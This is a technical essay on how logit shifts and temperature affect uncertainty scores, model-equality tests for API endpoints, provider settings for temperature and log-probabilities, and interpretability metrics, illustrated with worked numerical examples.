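For example, let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for tokens A, B and C. A context with h = (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and one with h = (1, 2) gives 1, 2 and 0. The two largest logits add up to 3 in both contexts. Adding v = (3, 0) to every row changes the logits to 8, 7 and 6 in the first context and to 4, 5 and 3 in the second, but leaves the probabilities the same at every temperature. The two largest logits now add up to 15 in the first context and 9 in the second, so LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty is lower in the first.

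Semantic Energy's reliability ranking of answers to different questions can change even if every logit in every context shifts by the same amount. Suppose the top group for one question contains three of five answers and has an average logit of 20, while the top group for another contains four of five and has an average logit of 14. Their energies are −12 and −11.2, so the first question's answer, with the lower energy, looks more reliable. If we add 10 to every logit, the energies become −18 and −19.2, and the second question's answer looks more reliable.

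Whether these scores work therefore depends on how a particular network turns out after training, so it has to be tested. The scores can be useful, just as probes on internal vectors can, but a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even if both make exactly the same predictions.

Ma, Pan and colleagues concede that logits aren't strictly energies and behave like them only because of initialization and regularization. They attribute this to cross-entropy being invariant to the scale of the logits, but it is invariant to adding the same constant to every logit, not to scaling them. Doubling the logits 10 and 9 to 20 and 18 raises the first token's probability from 0.731 to 0.881. This changes the loss, which is why a temperature can be fitted by minimizing it.

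The LogTokU paper uses the word the same way. Its example compares logits of 20 and 18 with logits of 30 and 28, which are each 10 higher.

### A measure that ignores the shift

A measure can use raw logits without depending on their level. Bregman information, for example, can measure how much several models disagree about the same context. For logits, it is the average of the models' log Z values minus the log Z of their average logits:

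| Model 1's logits | Model 2's logits | Average log Z | log Z of average logits | Bregman information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 3, 2 | 6.81 | 6.81 | 0 |
| 10, 9 | 2, 3 | 6.81 | 6.69 | 0.12 |
| 10, 9 | 22, 23 | 16.81 | 16.69 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the models have very different logits but identical probabilities, so the disagreement is zero. In the second row, they prefer different tokens. The third row adds 20 to both of model 2's logits, which raises each log Z column by 10 and leaves the difference unchanged. We could replace the logits with log-probabilities and get the same results.

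*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) uses the related idea of Bregman divergences to split a model's expected loss into bias and variance. This variance is also meant to capture uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, but it is measured by how much predictions differ. The drawback is that this method needs several predictions for the same context, for example from models with different training runs, while LogTokU needs only one.

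### How to isolate log Z

We could test what log Z contributes by replacing its value in each context with its average over all contexts and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The logits would keep their usual overall level, so LogTokU's formula would generally still work, but differences in log Z between contexts would be gone. Any drop in AUROC would measure how much those differences had helped. For questions where all the samples agree, Semantic Energy would rank answers by average log-probability.

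Log Z also depends on the average log-probability over the vocabulary, so a fall in AUROC wouldn't prove that raw logits contain information missing from the full set of probabilities. We could test for such information by replacing the average logit in each context with the average across all contexts, keeping the probabilities fixed. If AUROC then fell, the average logit must have been informative, but if it stayed the same, log Z would have been useful only as a summary of the probabilities.

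Neither the LogTokU paper nor the Semantic Energy paper reports either experiment. Ma, Chen and colleagues compared LogTokU with log-probability, averaging over tokens the same way for both. But LogTokU also uses other high-ranking tokens and combines them in a different formula, so the comparison changes several things at once.

A test that requires more compute would be to train two models identically, except with a strong penalty on log Z for only one. If LogTokU and Semantic Energy worked equally well on both, their performance would probably depend little on log Z.

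## Is the recalibrated model still the same function?

The answer depends on what we count as the model's output. The table shows how four kinds of change affect six possible outputs.

| Output | Adding a constant to all logits | Temperature | Nonlinear order-preserving method | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Next-token probabilities | Preserved | Changed | Changed | Changed |
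| Full token ranking in each context | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Top token | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Greedy text | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Probability of each sampled text | Preserved | Changed | Changed | Changed |

The constant can differ between contexts. "Changed" describes the usual case, since T = 1 changes nothing. "Not guaranteed" means that only some matrices preserve the output.

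Even if matrix scaling rarely changes the top token, it can often change the text that greedy decoding produces. If it has an independent 1% chance of changing the top token at each position, a 100-token greedy output has only about a 37% chance of staying the same.

### The case for calling it the same model

Temperature scaling doesn't change any top answer, and anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities exactly. At T = 2, tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the original 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

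A reversible change can still produce a different model, though. Multiplying every logit by −1 is also reversible, but it ranks the least likely token first. The argument therefore also needs the ranking to stay the same. Even then, it would treat some models as the same that most people would call different. For example, cubing the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, which is reversible and keeps the order, but raises A's probability from 0.665 to 0.999.

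Undoing a temperature also requires knowing what it was, and we can't work that out from the probabilities alone. Probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 could come from logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 at T = 1, from 2, 1 and 0 at T = 2, or from 10, 5 and 0 at T = 10. But the same T applies in every context, so we only need to find it once. If we know that token A's log-odds against token B were originally 1 in some context and are now 0.5, then T is 2, and we can restore the original probabilities in every other context too.

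Rounding can make the loss permanent. At T = 0.01, the probability of C in the example is about e⁻²⁰⁰. A program that stores probabilities as 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds this to zero, and changing the temperature later cannot recover the original value. Storing log-probabilities avoids this.

### The case for calling it a different model

Temperature changes the model's loss, the text it produces when sampled and any decision that depends on its confidence. A program that acts on the top answer only when its probability is above 0.6 would act at T = 1, where A has probability 0.665, but not at T = 2, where A has 0.506.

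A threshold like this often comes from the gains and losses of acting. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 2, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and doing nothing gains 0. With a probability p of being right, acting gains 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. If answers like A are really right 66.5% of the time, acting gains about 0.33 per case. If they are right 50.6% of the time, acting loses about 0.47 per case, so doing nothing is better even though the ranking is the same.

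With two options, a user who knows the temperature can correct for this by moving the threshold, since 0.6 at T = 1 corresponds to 0.55 at T = 2 for every question. With three or more, there may be no equivalent threshold. Suppose that in another context A has a probability of 0.59, B has 0.41 and C has almost none. At T = 1, A is below the 0.6 threshold, so the program shouldn't act. But at T = 2, A has about 0.545 here and only 0.506 in the original context, so any threshold that lets the program act in the original context also makes it act in this one.

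Temperature can also change how often a model gives each answer overall. Suppose a model labels film reviews, giving "positive" a probability of 90% for a third of them and 30% for the rest. If a program samples one label per review, the expected share of positive labels is:

| How the program chooses labels | Positive labels |
|---|---|
| Top label | 33% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 43% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 50% |
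| Sampling at T = 2 | 51% |

Mattei and Loureiro point out that raising the temperature evens out the distribution for each input but not necessarily the overall proportions of the labels. Here the two labels are equally common at T = 1 but slightly unbalanced at T = 2.

If any difference in probabilities makes a different function, most deployed models aren't the same function from one request to the next. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks. The log-probability of each possible next token kept fluctuating around its average. One cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. A workable test of sameness therefore has to allow some variation, and how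 much is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

### The same up to temperature

A weaker standard ignores temperature altogether. Two models are the same up to temperature if there is one positive number β such that

log(qᵢ / qⱼ) = β log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

for every pair of tokens in every context, where p is one model's probability and q is the other's. This relation has the properties we expect of sameness. Every model is related to itself with β = 1. If one model is related to another by β, the second is related to the first by 1/β. And if we apply T = 2 and then T = 3, the result is related to the original by T = 6.

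In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C isn't "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because 68 °F isn't twice 50 °F. The table applies this idea to the logits in one context.

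| What we may do to the logits | Type of scale | What stays true for logits of 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply any strictly increasing function | Ordinal | A ranks above B |
| Multiply by a positive number and add a constant | Interval | A's lead over C is twice its lead over B |
| Add a constant | Difference | A is 2.718 times as probable as B |

If we care only about rankings, logits are an ordinal scale. If we treat models that differ only in temperature as the same, logits are an interval scale, because changing the temperature preserves the ratios between log-odds. If we care about the exact probabilities, the only change we can make to the logits is to add the same constant to all of them.

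Using one temperature for every context also preserves the ratios between logit gaps in different contexts. If token A's logit exceeds token B's by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, the first gap is three times the second at every temperature. An input-dependent temperature doesn't preserve that ratio, though it still preserves the ratios between gaps within each context.

The comparison with thermometers is imperfect because a reading of 20 degrees needs a unit, whereas a probability of 0.7 already means that the event should happen 7 times out of 10. Changing a model's temperature without telling its users is like converting a thermometer's readings to Fahrenheit but leaving "°C" on the display. This objection doesn't apply if users know the temperature, because they can convert the probabilities back.

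Counting two models as the same when they differ only in temperature can also be far too generous. Suppose the top token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a logit 20 higher than every other token's. Its probability is about 0.9999 at T = 1 but 0.00002 at T = 100, where sampling would produce almost random tokens. Treating these models as the same may suit a researcher who wants to know which tokens a model ranks higher and by what relative amounts, but not a customer who needs readable text.

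Two models whose single-token probabilities differ only by temperature can also rank whole texts differently, as in the earlier example with AC, BD and BE.

### How many samples reveal the temperature

We can't infer the temperature from greedy text, but we can infer it from sampled text if we know the original model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each sampled token adds on average. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, each token adds an average of 0.060 nats against T = 2 if the true temperature is 1, and 0.067 nats against T = 1 if it is 2. After 100 independent samples, the total is about 6 nats or more, which typically favours the right temperature by at least 400 to 1.

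To test which temperature was used, we average the original logits of the sampled tokens. We expect an average of about 1.58 at T = 1 and 1.32 at T = 2. If the two temperatures were equally likely beforehand, an average above 1.455 favours T = 1. With 100 samples, this rule is wrong about 3% of the time when T = 1 and 4% of the time when T = 2.

Closer temperatures take many more samples to tell apart. Reaching the same strength of evidence for T = 1 versus T = 1.1 takes about 3,400 samples. A long answer contains many tokens, but those the model is nearly certain about provide very little evidence about the temperature.

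Without a reference to compare against, we can't tell from samples whether a model has been recalibrated, however many we draw. We could learn that A appears 50.6% of the time, B 30.7% and C 18.6%, but not whether those are one model's original probabilities or another model's probabilities at T = 2.

### Testing which model a provider serves

This has become a practical problem for people whose programs send prompts to a model through an API, because the provider could switch to a cheaper model or change the original without telling them. Researchers have developed tests to detect such changes, and the tests differ in whether a change of temperature counts as a different model.

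*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether texts from an API come from exactly the same distribution as texts from a reference model with the same decoding settings. An undisclosed temperature would make the two distributions differ, so the test should detect it given enough samples.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead try to ignore the temperature. Honest providers choose different decoding settings and often don't document them, so an exact test can raise false alarms. Their method needs a local copy of the advertised model and works as follows:

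1. Use the local copy to find the surprisal of each response, which is the sum of −log p over its tokens. Subtract the total that the model would expect, which is the sum of its next-token entropies, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the response's score.
2. Repeat this for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and choose the one at which the scores of all the responses add up to nearly zero.
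3. Count the responses that still score above 3, and compare the count with what the real model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

Suppose a 30-token response contains A, B and C ten times each, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0 at every position. Its score is about 4.8 at T = 1, which is suspicious, but only 2.3 at T = 2. If most responses look like this, a higher temperature explains their high scores. If only a few do, the fitted temperature stays near 1 and their scores stay high.

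Mei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, as served by many providers. When they requested a temperature of 0.5 from the Qwen providers, the average fitted temperature was 0.498. This is strong evidence that text alone can reveal a temperature, at least to someone with a copy of the model.

With 200 requests per test, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time for each of 26 ordinary endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Mei and colleagues simulated dishonest providers by replacing 10% of the responses with another model's. In 13 of 16 cases, the method detected the replacement at least 69% of the time. The hardest model to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier release of the same size. With long responses from that model's own developer, the method almost never detected the replacement.

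Fitting the temperature raised detection rates from zero to 33%, 69% and 100% in three of the four main comparisons. Without fitting, the threshold for raising an alarm had to be very high because the test had to accept the real model at any legitimate temperature.

An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test also detected nothing when it had to accept the same range of settings. The original is meant to compare two models under identical settings, so this result doesn't show that it is a poor test of equality.

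Mei and colleagues allow temperature changes and other settings, such as penalties on repeated words, which can change token rankings. When they left those penalties out, the method wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of tests with short responses. With the penalties included, it still flagged an endpoint documented to add its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model) in 79% of tests with short responses and 99% with long ones. Someone has to decide whether such an endpoint is serving the same model, because the statistics can't determine this.

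### Testing for changes in log-probabilities

When an API returns log-probabilities, a test can use them directly. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" several times, request one token of output each time, and average each returned token's log-probability across the requests. They repeat this later and measure how much the averages have changed. To check whether the difference exceeds normal fluctuation, they shuffle the two sets of results together many times and recalculate the difference each time.

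They tried this on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, which they altered by known amounts. The log-probability test could detect a single step of further training. It also worked well when they deleted only one in 1,024 of a model's weights. A test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions required deleting one in 16, and Gao and colleagues' test required deleting half. A model can therefore change measurably while its answers stay much the same.

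Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 likely changes. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. In one case, the returned tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, so the function was the same in its probabilities but not in its text. The provider had probably made a superficial change to how it turned tokens into text.

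Whether these tests detect a temperature can depend on where the provider applies it. A provider could set T = 1.5 in the decoder or build it into the weights, with identical effects on sampled text. In principle, the tests should give these results:

| Test | T = 1.5 in the decoder | T = 1.5 in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' equality test | Different | Different |
| Log-probabilities reported before temperature | Same | Different |
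| Log-probabilities reported after temperature | Different | Different |
| Mei and colleagues' test with a fitted temperature | Same | Same |

### What providers let users see and change

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 164, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8, and the others for the top 20.

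The log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens are enough to calculate the log-odds between any two of them at any temperature, but not their probabilities after the temperature changes. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.76, the next 19 have 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.05 is split equally among tokens we can't see. At T = 2, the top token's probability is about 0.20 if there are 50 unseen tokens and about 0.05 if there are 5,000. Mattei and Loureiro's result that log-probabilities are as good as logits for changing the temperature therefore applies only if we have them for the whole vocabulary.

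Chauvin and colleagues define log-probabilities as the values at T = 1, before any sampling temperature is applied, but a provider could instead report them afterwards. If an API accepts a temperature, users can check by sending the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 2 and comparing the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities. The difference will halve at T = 2 if the values are reported after the temperature is applied, and stay the same apart from small fluctuations if they are reported before. This affects calibration because a temperature fitted to values that already include a sampling temperature of 0.5 will be twice as high as one fitted to the original values.

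The documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library on RubyDoc.info lists temperatures from 0 to 2 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. Many of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more restrictive. A user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 nano accepts only the default temperature of 1. APIYI, which resells access to models, reports that GPT-6 Astra also rejects the temperature setting. EvoLink, another reseller, says that GPT-6 models differ in their support for temperature and log-probabilities.

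Anthropic has also moved away from the temperature setting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it let users set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It removed temperature, top-p and top-k from Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a program sends them, but according to the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, non-default values for Opus 4.7 cause an error. An error is more helpful, because a user whose setting is ignored may think the temperature has changed.

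Some endpoints accept a temperature setting but appear to ignore it. Mei and colleagues compared outputs at T = 0 and T = 1 for 20 prompts and found no statistically significant difference at 6 of the 36 endpoints they classified. A test with so few prompts could miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove that all six ignored the setting.

In newer models, users often control effort instead of temperature. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for how deeply the model thinks, how fast it runs and how much it costs. Unlike temperature, effort can change the token ranking, because a model that reasons for longer writes more tokens before its answer and so chooses the answer in a different context.

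Users can sometimes measure the decoder's temperature without a copy of the model. OpenAI describes a logit bias option that adds a number from −100 to 100 to a token's logit before sampling. If the program adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, adding 1 to B's logit raises its log-odds against A by 1/T. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 2, the log-odds of B against A rise from −0.5 to 0. A user could estimate this rise from the frequencies of A and B in many samples. But the method can't find a temperature that a developer has built into the weights, because the bias is then added to logits that have already been divided by that temperature.

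### Interpretability metrics and confidence

Researchers who study how a network works often simplify it, for example by switching off some of its parts, and check whether the result still behaves like the original. They commonly compare the two models in three ways:

- **Top-token agreement** is the share of contexts in which both models have the same top token.
- **Logit difference** is the gap between the logits of two chosen tokens, usually a right answer and a wrong one.
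- **KL divergence** measures how far the whole distribution has moved.

Each metric treats confidence differently. The table compares four possible copies with an original model whose logits in one context are 1.1, 1 and 0.

| Copy | Logits of A, B and C | Same top token | A's logit minus B's | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every logit 10 higher | 11.1, 11, 10 | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
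| Right ranking, half the scale | 0.55, 0.5, 0 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| A and B swapped | 1, 1.1, 0 | No | −0.1 | 0.004 |
| C much lower | 1.1, 1, −3 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.294 |

The half-scale copy has the right ranking but the wrong confidence. Its top-token agreement is perfect, but its logit difference is half what it should be. Its KL divergence is higher than that of the copy with A and B swapped, even though the swapped copy gives a different answer. The last copy matches the original on the first two metrics but has by far the largest KL divergence, because C's probability has fallen from 0.149 to 0.009.

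These metrics correspond to different rows of the table at the start of this section. Top-token agreement is the right metric if only greedy answers matter. KL divergence is useful when sampling, since it determines how many samples are needed to detect the difference. Reaching 6 nats of evidence takes about 300 samples for the half-scale copy, 1,400 for the swapped copy and 20 for the copy with a lower C. Logit difference is sensitive to scale, but only for the two chosen tokens.

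The choice of metric therefore affects which claims an experiment can support. The half-scale copy supports a claim to have found the parts of a network that choose its answer, but not a claim to have explained how confident the network is. When Tighidet and colleagues switched off entropy neurons, for example, they counted how many greedy answers changed category. That count misses changes in certainty that left the answer the same, which are the main effect we would expect from neurons that act like a temperature.

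Reporting several metrics helps, but it doesn't separate a change of scale from other changes. Researchers could separate them by using Mei and colleagues' approach and fitting one temperature to the simplified model before calculating the KL divergence. T = 0.5 brings the divergence to zero for the half-scale copy, but no temperature brings it below about 0.004 for the swapped copy. The same calculation could show how much of the overconfidence in Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm was only a change of scale.

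The fit should use one temperature for many contexts. Fitting to this context alone gives the copy with a much lower C a temperature of about 3.8 and reduces its KL divergence from 0.294 to less than 0.001, which is an almost perfect match. But the same temperature would make the copy far too uncertain in any context where its logits were already right.
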